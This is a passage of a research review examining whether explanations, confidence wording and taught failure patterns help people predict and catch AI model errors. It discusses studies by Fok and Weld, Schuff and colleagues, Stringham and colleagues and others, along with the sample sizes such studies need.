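The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, who could recover from an error on only four questions. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, which is unlikely for two different measures and makes the evidence for the gain in recovery less certain. The visual puzzles and the LSAT questions also involved different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason the results differed.

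### When an answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI has to say whether there is a way through a maze. If it just answers "yes", a person can check this only by solving the maze. If it also draws the path, they can simply check whether the path crosses a wall.

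Checking the explanation may confirm a right answer without exposing a wrong one. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because there may be another way through. The explanation also has to match the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to one of them proves little, because a person would need to see the shortest path to each.

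Most explanations in research don't let the reader check the answer directly, as a path drawn through a maze does. Highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld describe two ways such explanations fail. The AI may be wrong for a reason that sounds plausible, so the reader doesn't suspect a mistake. It may also be right for a bad reason, which may lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer.

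Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the answer. In the five tasks where people could verify it, people with the AI's help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people with the AI's help did not outperform both. In the remaining three, they outperformed both but did about as well without explanations.

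The evidence doesn't support so neat a division, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. They classed the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT study as not allowing verification, but ChatGPT-5's arguments about LSAT questions later helped people a great deal. Either the newer arguments were easier to check, or explanations can help in some other way. The account needs a measure of how easy an explanation is to check that doesn't depend on knowing whether it helped.

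An earlier set of experiments came closer to providing one by directly varying the effort of checking. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. They proposed that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they argued, many people will accept the answer.

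The results fit this idea. For easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. For harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, because following a path was much less work than finding one. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. This qualifies Fok and Weld's account, since whether an explanation is worth checking can depend on the person and the task.

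It may also explain why so few people opened the sources in the study by Kim and colleagues, where reading a web page could take more time than the question seemed worth. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path stays fairly easy to follow as the maze gets harder. With exam problems, the solution usually becomes harder to check as the problem gets harder.

### Before there is an answer to check

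Someone predicting whether an AI will fail has no answer to check yet. A path drawn through one maze lets a person check the AI's answer for that maze, but it doesn't show whether the AI will solve the next one. The clues that helped people in these studies, such as contradictions and conflicting sources, appear only once the model has answered. Explanations that are easy to check may help an overseer who can wait for each answer, but they won't help one who has to decide in advance which cases to give to the AI.

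Catching errors can still help people predict later ones if they notice what the errors have in common. Fok and Weld mention that a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. These photographers know what kind of scene causes the problem, so they don't need an explanation of each exposure setting.

Faithfulness also matters more for predicting failures than for checking a single answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can misdescribe how the AI reached its answer and still be useful, as long as it lets people verify that answer. They limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people predict how well a model will generalize. Suppose an AI finds its way through mazes by always keeping to the left-hand wall, which in some mazes leads round in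 a circle. A person can check any answer it gives by looking at the drawn path, but they need to know that it follows the left-hand wall to predict which mazes it will fail on.

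## Why does confidence rise when prediction does not improve?

People seem to judge how well they can predict a model partly by how clear its explanations are, but a clear explanation may contain little that helps them predict the next output. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident with GPT-4's explanations, while their accuracy rose by only two points. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between people's ratings of explanations and their accuracy. Such ratings may measure the wrong thing, so in *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked people directly whether they felt able to predict a system, and tested whether they could.

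### Feeling able to predict a system

Their questionnaire has six statements, which people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The score is the average. There are two statements on each of three topics:

- **Overall predictability**, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."
- **Experience of the system**, such as "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves."
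- **Consistency**, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."

Schuff and colleagues first tested the questionnaire's statements on 200 people, who studied a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The average score was about two points lower for the most random version of the system than for the most consistent one, so the scores can reflect real differences in predictability.

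The main experiment had another 200 participants and used a simple, transparent classifier that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. It adds up a score for each word, so an explanation that shows the scores is faithful by construction. The classifier handles negation badly, labeling "Not too bad at all!" negative and "I don't like this restaurant very much!" positive. Anyone who notices this pattern can predict many of its failures.

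Participants studied 20 reviews with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 20 new ones. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews in each set. Six groups of 25 people saw either no explanations or the classifier's word scores, shown as heatmaps over the words or as bar charts. Three of these groups could also type their own sentences. Two more groups of 25 saw no explanations and worked with a classifier that had random noise in its word scores.

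| What the researchers varied | Felt predictability | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | Changed (*p* = .03) | No clear change (*p* = .24) |
| Random noise | No clear change (*p* = .67) | Fell (*p* < .01) |

Schuff and colleagues conclude that explanations change how predictable a system feels but not how accurately people predict it. The first row of the table doesn't quite support this. Felt predictability differed most clearly between heatmaps and bar charts (*p* = .010), which displayed the same information. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps raised felt predictability by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale (*p* = .06) and accuracy by about 5 percentage points (*p* = .13). The evidence for both effects is weak, and only slightly weaker for accuracy.

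With groups of 25, the estimates of accuracy are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for heatmaps runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 11. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Its results show that a change in presentation can alter how predictable a system feels, but they don't rule out that the explanations improved accuracy.

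The result for noise is clearer. The reported coefficients imply that accuracy fell by about 15 points with medium noise and 17 with high noise. Some fall was inevitable, because nobody can predict random changes. But people didn't report feeling less able to predict the system, even though the examples included repeated sentences that could reveal its inconsistency. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews, which made the classifier seem familiar. People did notice the randomness with the coloured shapes, which weren't familiar in this way. Participants saw no explanations of the noisy classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have alerted them to the noise.

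People who trusted the classifier more predicted it less accurately (*p* < .01), probably because the balanced test penalises people who expect the classifier to be right. Heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, but people who saw heatmaps trusted it less.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that their participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about how each worked and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for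 facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, people who know which facts an AI model uses may assume that they also know how it combines them.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP explanations. The AI used seven facts about a borrower and their loan to estimate the risk of a missed payment. It combined 100 decision trees, so the effect of one fact could depend on the others. SHAP gives each fact a single score for each borrower, which hides these interactions.

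One group of 107 people took part online, and another 40 took part with a researcher present. At each stage, they rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After studying SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting eight answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
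| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group gave 2.66 correct answers out of eight on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings fell after they learned the results, but not after they made the predictions. Writing an explanation led to a clear drop in ratings only for participants who were with a researcher, and those participants spent longer on it. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their knowledge.

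In the supervised sessions, some people built rules from a few memorable cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. These rules could miss the effect of another fact, such as the borrower's gender.

The explanations account for only part of the overconfidence. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, which was already higher than their final rating. The rise to 4.75 may be partly due to the extra time they spent with the AI, since no group spent that time without explanations. A disappointing test score might also lower people's ratings even if those ratings hadn't been too high. Online participants tended to lower theirs even when they got five of the eight answers right. Chromik and colleagues didn't test predictions without explanations, so they can't say whether the explanations made predictions more accurate.

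The illusion may be stronger in AI novices than in experts. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that novices benefit less from explanations but are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason. Easy access to answers could also strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

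### Longer explanations and surer wording

Confidence can also come from the way a model writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with explanations of the answers given by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Many of the questions were too hard for the participants to answer alone, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

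The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In the paper's illustration, a model assigns its answer a 46% chance of being right, while a reader of its explanation assigns it 95%. They measured two differences between people and models: how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers (the calibration gap) and how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap).

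People tended to overestimate how often the answers were right when they saw the models' default explanations. Some participants saw explanations in three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, but the extra length couldn't make the answers more accurate because the models had chosen them before writing the explanations.

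Both gaps narrowed when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, for example when the explanation for a low-confidence answer opened with an expression of doubt. Wording can therefore improve people's judgement if it indicates how reliable the answer is. But participants judged answers they could already see, and nobody has shown that the same change would help people predict a model's next mistake.

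### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An explanation leaves some questions about a model unanswered. If people unknowingly fill those gaps with their own assumptions, they may feel able to predict things that the explanation gives them no basis for predicting.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI's score for an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. When a feature attribution showed that a fact had lowered the score, four of them took this as evidence of how changing that fact would affect the score. The attribution doesn't show this. A model might, for example, mark down applicants with very few loans and also those with very many, so a negative attribution for "number of loans" would not show whether more or fewer loans would raise the score.

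All nine made a similar mistake with another kind of explanation, a curve showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. They took the curve's shape or steepness as a measure of how much that fact had contributed to the current score. Seeing several explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One person judged a fact's importance from the curves, then took a feature attribution that seemed to agree as proof that the curves could be read that way.

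Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person answered ten questions about one type of explanation. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. Some people had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question. For others, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that could. Nobody had the chatbot during the test. The table shows how often people recognised that a question was unanswerable.

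| Practice before the test | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People may have scored low in the first row partly because they expected survey questions to have answers. The chatbots could also have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. That can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because people who had used the full chatbot also did about 13 points better on the questions that the explanation could answer.

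The study didn't measure how confident people were in their answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about overconfidence. Participants did rate how easy the explanations were to understand. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although the full chatbot had raised overall accuracy from 49.3% to 76.0% for feature attributions and from 40.1% to 72.0% for curves. In an earlier study of four types of explanation, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest when they understood the information shown but misjudged what was missing.

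### When self-reports can be used

In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, scores for felt predictability were almost unrelated to how well people predicted the classifier (*r* = .05, *p* = .478). After the researchers adjusted for trust, time spent and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did predict it somewhat better (*p* = .01). Trust may have hidden this link, because people with high scores also tended to trust the classifier, and trust was associated with lower accuracy. A researcher who has only the questionnaire scores can't make this adjustment, and would learn very little about who could predict the classifier.

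Self-reports may be more informative in some conditions. Baer and colleagues found them informative when heatmaps were fully faithful, though users can rarely check whether they are. The scores for the coloured shapes suggest that ratings are also more informative when people can't rely on their own opinion of the right answer.

Ratings are least suited to choosing between explanations, because they can be too low as well as too high. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), another survey, cites a study in which explanations that revealed a model's workings improved people's scores on a test of understanding but didn't make them feel they understood the model better. For feature attributions, the chatbot that only pointed out limits made people better at interpreting the explanation, but they rated it as less detailed, so a designer who went by that rating would have removed the warnings.

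Researchers can still use self-reports to learn whether people find an explanation confusing or would want to use it. They can also ask for a confidence rating with each prediction, which shows whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. A rating is most believable as evidence of how well someone can predict a model after that person has seen their own test results. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, the amount people lowered their ratings at that point depended on how many answers they had got right. By then, though, the researchers already have the test score, which is a more direct measure.

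## Does teaching people a model's failure patterns work better?

People may be able to predict a model's failures by learning where it fails, even if they don't know why. A failure pattern describes a kind of input on which a model errs unusually often. Photographers use one when they override automatic exposure in snow. In one small study, people predicted a language model's failures better after learning such patterns. This is more encouraging than most results for explanations, but the studies in this section did not directly compare teaching patterns with giving explanations. Some of the gain may also come from how the researchers scored the answers.

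### What people learn by themselves

People can learn where a model fails by watching it, as they did when Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave them feedback. How quickly they learn depends on the pattern of the failures. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. They use "error boundary" to mean the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong.

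Participants in the study played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Players could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning where Marvin failed.

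In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so, before working out that colour didn't matter.

Players earned more when a single condition described all of Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also did better when Marvin failed consistently, and generally did worse when the objects had more features. Each experimental condition had 25 players, but the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but couldn't learn the pattern. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little research has since compared different patterns of errors.

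Someone who knows a failure pattern can sometimes prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers made an AI stop attacking under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could draw the enemy out of that corner before the AI failed.

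Language models' failures rarely follow such simple patterns. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements to study what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, literature and mathematics.

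For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimate. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour made people more likely to revise their estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a right answer did not.

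When a human student answers a question correctly, it makes sense to expect them to get a similar or easier one right. The same inference can be wrong for a language model. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of football players in one problem but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

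Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people overestimate them. Of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's estimated expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when the researchers assumed that people would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of it. But at that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong, and the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. People would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, compared with 61% for the much weaker Alpaca. This difference is too small to show that stronger models are harder to predict. More importantly, people expected all eight models to succeed on questions they would fail.

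### Turning errors into lessons

A teaching programme can correct these expectations, but someone first has to find the patterns. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out a process that has these steps:

1. Run the model on a set of test items and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Look for groups of similar items that contain many errors.
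3. Describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
4. Turn the descriptions into advice about when to use the model, and let people practise applying it.
5. Test whether people have learned when to rely on the model.

Two numbers help to decide which groups are worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

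Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table shows three groups of questions someone might find. The last column gives the false-alarm rate for a person who flags every question in the group and no others.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global statistics | 50 | 40 | 25% | 1.25 | 5% |
| Any question with a calculation | 120 | 280 | 60% | 0.43 | 35% |
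| Dates of treaties | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.00 | 0.1% |

That person's hit rate equals the coverage. With the calculation group, they would catch most of the errors but also reject 280 correct answers. The treaty group is a reliable warning, but it contains too few errors to justify a lesson. Global statistics is probably the best of the three to teach, although the person would still miss 150 errors.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group of problems as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones. They looked for such groups in 4,900 school mathematics problems, which teachers' standards divide into 49 skills. Five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 Turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors. Only one qualified for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still miss almost nine in ten errors. These figures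 leave out one skill with 0% accuracy, which they treated as an outlier, although it might have been the easiest pattern to teach.

In a set of exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's error ratio was above 0.5 for all five mathematics subjects, so those subjects together included every mathematics error. From this, people can learn to be careful with mathematics, but not which questions the model will get wrong.

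Describing a group automatically is also difficult. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write a description from examples inside and outside each group. Their program then searched for counterexamples and had the model revise the description. For one group of photographs, the first description mentioned highways at night. After the program found a photograph of a busy city street that resembled this description, the model added that the highways were uncongested.

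Stringham and colleagues tested how well this method and three others recovered known failure patterns. Another language model rated each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The method by Mozannar and colleagues scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. The test measured only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method could score well while also producing misleading ones.

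### Teaching helped with photographs but not exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues carried out the whole process with two tasks. In the first, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer.

The researchers looked for groups of items where people tended to rely on the AI too much or too little, and turned each group into a lesson. People tried an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the group, advice on whether to use the AI for it, accuracy figures and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

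The table shows average accuracy for about 50 people in each condition. Some people also saw the advice during the test, beside each item that belonged to one of the groups.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |
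| No lessons, advice during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons and advice during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 points (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). They made no clear difference on the exam questions.

It isn't clear that the descriptions caused the gain on the photographs. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which could fit almost any photograph in the set. People whose lessons had only examples and feedback scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference from lessons with descriptions could easily be due to chance. The lessons without descriptions also used groups found by a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

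The result for the exam questions doesn't show that failure patterns are useless either, because everyone, including people without lessons, saw a card with the AI's accuracy on different kinds of question. For GPT-3.5, the card listed 86% for psychology and sociology, 44% for moral scenarios and 42% for global facts. The "untaught" group had already seen a simple list of failure patterns. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also included a statement that it couldn't answer, which gave people another warning.

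Using team accuracy to judge the lessons has a more basic problem, which is that people could learn the patterns well without scoring any higher. When they recognize that GPT-3.5 will probably be wrong, they still have to answer the question themselves, and without help they were right only 52.8% of the time.

### Warnings that people could not always use

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) found a similar problem when people received warnings about particular items. The study tested 225 people on fake hotel reviews, satellite images or bird photographs. Each person judged 30 items alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and warnings.

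The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. The warnings appeared beside the items in the weak groups and stated either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often it confused two classes. Participants therefore didn't have to remember the patterns or decide when they applied.

People who had the AI and warnings did better than people without AI on the reviews (*p* < .001) and the birds (*p* = .048). They did not do significantly better on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help.

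The warnings clearly helped in one of the weak groups, which contained two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers. The warnings eliminated this drop in performance.

The warnings did not improve accuracy on either weak group of hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI. But there were only two possible answers, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever its stated accuracy was 20% would have been right on 80% of those reviews. Evidently, people can know that a model is likely to be wrong and still not act on it.

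### Testing whether people can predict failures

Stringham and colleagues therefore measured failure prediction instead of team accuracy. They reused exam questions and failure patterns from Mozannar and colleagues' study. Twenty people each read 20 questions and, for each one, said they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the patterns, practised with feedback and judged the same 20 questions again.

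Eighteen of the 20 people scored higher after the lessons (*p* = .0009). The average gain was almost nine tenths of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.88). People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for those with one. But at least one person still scored only 25% after the lessons.

The gain varied widely between subjects. The table shows some of the largest changes.

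| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | .13 | .87 |
| No taught pattern applied | .00 | .63 |
| Sociology | .33 | .67 |
| Elementary mathematics | .60 | .92 |
| High school statistics | .50 | .31 |
| Machine learning | .50 | .08 |
| Moral scenarios | .64 | .12 |

The lessons mentioned almost all of the subjects where people improved, but none of the four where they got worse: moral scenarios, machine learning, statistics and anatomy. People seem to have applied the patterns to questions they didn't fit. They had learned that GPT-3.5 did well on sociology, and may have assumed that moral scenarios were similar. Before the lessons, they expected it to fail in 16 of about 25 judgements on moral scenarios, and afterwards in only three. They may also have applied a warning about mathematics to machine learning and statistics, which made them expect too many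 failures.

A more precise list might have prevented some of these mistakes. The card in the earlier study listed GPT-3.5's accuracy on moral scenarios as 44%. The automatically written patterns didn't mention moral scenarios, so people had to guess which pattern applied.

Five of the 20 questions, those where no taught pattern applied, may have inflated the average gain. The right response to them was apparently to recognize that the lessons gave no guidance, which nobody could have done before the lessons. If these questions counted towards the overall score, the rise from 0 to 63% in their row of the table would alone have added about 16 points, which could be most of the average gain. Without them, a simple average over the 14 subjects still rises from about 45% to 55%, so some benefit probably remains.

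The other questions may have had the same problem. The paper describes its measure as predicting whether the model will succeed, but an appendix caption refers to the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the lessons. If the score measured agreement with the lessons rather than with GPT-3.5's actual answers, people could have improved their scores just by remembering them.

The design has other weaknesses. People judged the same questions twice, and no comparison group did so without the lessons, so the study can't show how much they would have improved just by thinking again. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' network. In a pilot with six online workers, the researchers were confident that only two had understood the task. Acquaintances may have understood it better, but they may also have tried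 harder to do what the researchers wanted. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by the time the study appeared in December 2025.

Stringham and colleagues argue that their measure detected a benefit that measuring team accuracy had missed. This is plausible, since a person can foresee an error without being able to correct it. But they didn't measure team accuracy. The two studies also differed in their participants and in what people knew before the lessons, so the measure may not be the only reason for the different results. A stronger test would randomly assign people to lessons, explanations or neither, and have everyone predict the model's failures on new questions.

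### Keeping patterns useful when models change

If a failure pattern is simple enough to teach, developers have an obvious reason to try to fix it. Cabrera and colleagues point out that fixing it is often difficult, because retraining can need a lot of new data and may cause failures elsewhere. Knowing the patterns can help people work with a flawed model in the meantime, but each pattern describes a particular version of the model and may not hold after an update.

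An outdated pattern can do more harm than the original errors. Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects and is wrong only about the 20 small circles. A player who knows this overrides it on those and accepts the other 80 judgements, earning 80 × $0.04 = $3.20. An update then fixes the small circles but makes Marvin wrong about ten large squares. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If the player keeps using the old pattern, they now accept 70 right judgements and ten wrong ones:

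70 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $1.20

The player earns $2.00 less with the more accurate AI. Someone who knew the new pattern would earn $3.60.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes updating models in ways that remain compatible with what users expect. For example, a developer could penalize new errors on inputs the old version got right. This would protect what people have learned, whether from experience or from lessons.

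Cabrera and colleagues suggest that when an update changes a model's behaviour, new descriptions should be issued with it. Developers would have to measure every taught pattern again and tell people which ones no longer apply. They would also need to look for new patterns, because the new failures might fall outside the old groups. The test items have to resemble what people use the model for, since no method can find a failure that never appears in the data.

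Developers could also check the wording of a pattern before they release it, by asking people which new inputs fit it. This might have shown that people would confuse moral scenarios with sociology. Patterns would be harder to keep current for a model that rarely fails, because each new version might produce too few errors to reveal a pattern.

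## Which weaknesses in the studies could change the answer?

Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, so explanations could help a little even though no one has shown it. Some other weaknesses probably make explanations look more useful than they would be at work. Researchers have also rarely tested whether experts can predict a system's failures in their own field, where the results might differ.

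### How many people a study needs

Suppose people predict 65% of a model's outputs correctly without explanations and 70% with them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, each group then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

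responses. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Here,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

This assumes that every response is independent, as if each came from a different person judging a different item. In practice each person makes many predictions, and someone who understands the model will get most of them right. Twenty answers from one person therefore contain less information than one answer from each of 20 people. Researchers correct for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of predictions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 predictions per person and a ρ of 0.1, a study needs 2.9 times as many responses.

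| Gain to detect, starting from 65% | Independent responses per group | People per group, 20 predictions each, ρ = 0 | People per group, 20 predictions each, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 8,800 | 440 | 1,275 |
| 5 points | about 1,370 | 69 | 199 |
| 10 points | about 325 | 17 | 48 |

Many of the groups in these studies had between 15 and 50 people. On the same assumptions, the smallest gain a study could reliably detect would be about 10 points with 50 people per group and about 17 points with 15. Testing the same people with and without explanations reduces the number needed, but then improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

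Using the same few items for everyone causes a separate problem, because an explanation may help with one item and mislead people about another. Suppose the effect of explanations varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 items, the average effect has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, however many people take part. That error is too large to establish whether a five-point gain would hold for other items, which would take about 70 items.

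### "No effect found" is not "no effect"

A small study that finds no difference may have missed a real one. Kruschel and colleagues compared a chatbot with written answers in a study of 42 participants, and the average errors of the two groups differed by only 2.86 bike rentals. Because the difference was so small, they did not expect a much larger sample to change the result. But their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to 15 against it. Participants beat the model by about 21 rentals on average, so the chatbot could have improved or worsened their accuracy considerably.

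To show that an explanation has no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say five points. They then test whether the data rule out a gain of five points or more and, separately, a loss of five points or more. If the data rule out both, any effect is too small to matter. In practice, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. An interval from −3 to +3 passes. So does one from +1 to +4, which shows a real but unimportant gain. An interval from −4 to +12 fails because the study was too small to rule out a gain of five points or more.

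If the explanation has no effect and accuracy is about 65%, a study needs about 1,560 independent responses per group to have an 80% chance of passing this test, slightly more than it needs to detect a five-point gain. None of Hase and Bansal's 20 results could have passed, because even the narrowest of their intervals was too wide. The evidence therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless for prediction, but it does count against large, general benefits, because several of the studies would probably have detected them.

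A study can also find no benefit because its explanations gave people little useful new information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies by estimating how much information the explanations added to what people already knew. In a study of deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In a study of positive and negative texts, people improved little, and the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people couldn't work out themselves. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

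### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can stay the same while people miss more of an AI's errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that making explanations more persuasive did not clearly change people's average accuracy. But people took longer to decide and relied more on the AI's predictions, and their reliance rose at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right.

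Balanced tests show whether people can tell failures from successes, but not how useful that skill would be with a system that rarely fails. Someone with Ben's hit rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of about 19% would be correct on about 80% of the items they flagged in a balanced test. If the model failed on only 2% of items, about one flag in 13 would be correct. An overseer who had to investigate every flag might soon stop doing so.

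People may also behave differently when errors are rare. Kruschel and colleagues think that showing equal numbers of good and bad predictions may have affected how reliable their model seemed, and so how much people relied on it. They plan to use a more realistic error rate in their full study. People who see a model fail on half the items have good reason to look for failures, so such tests may overstate how many failures an overseer would catch at work.

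### Does predicting the AI carry over to real decisions?

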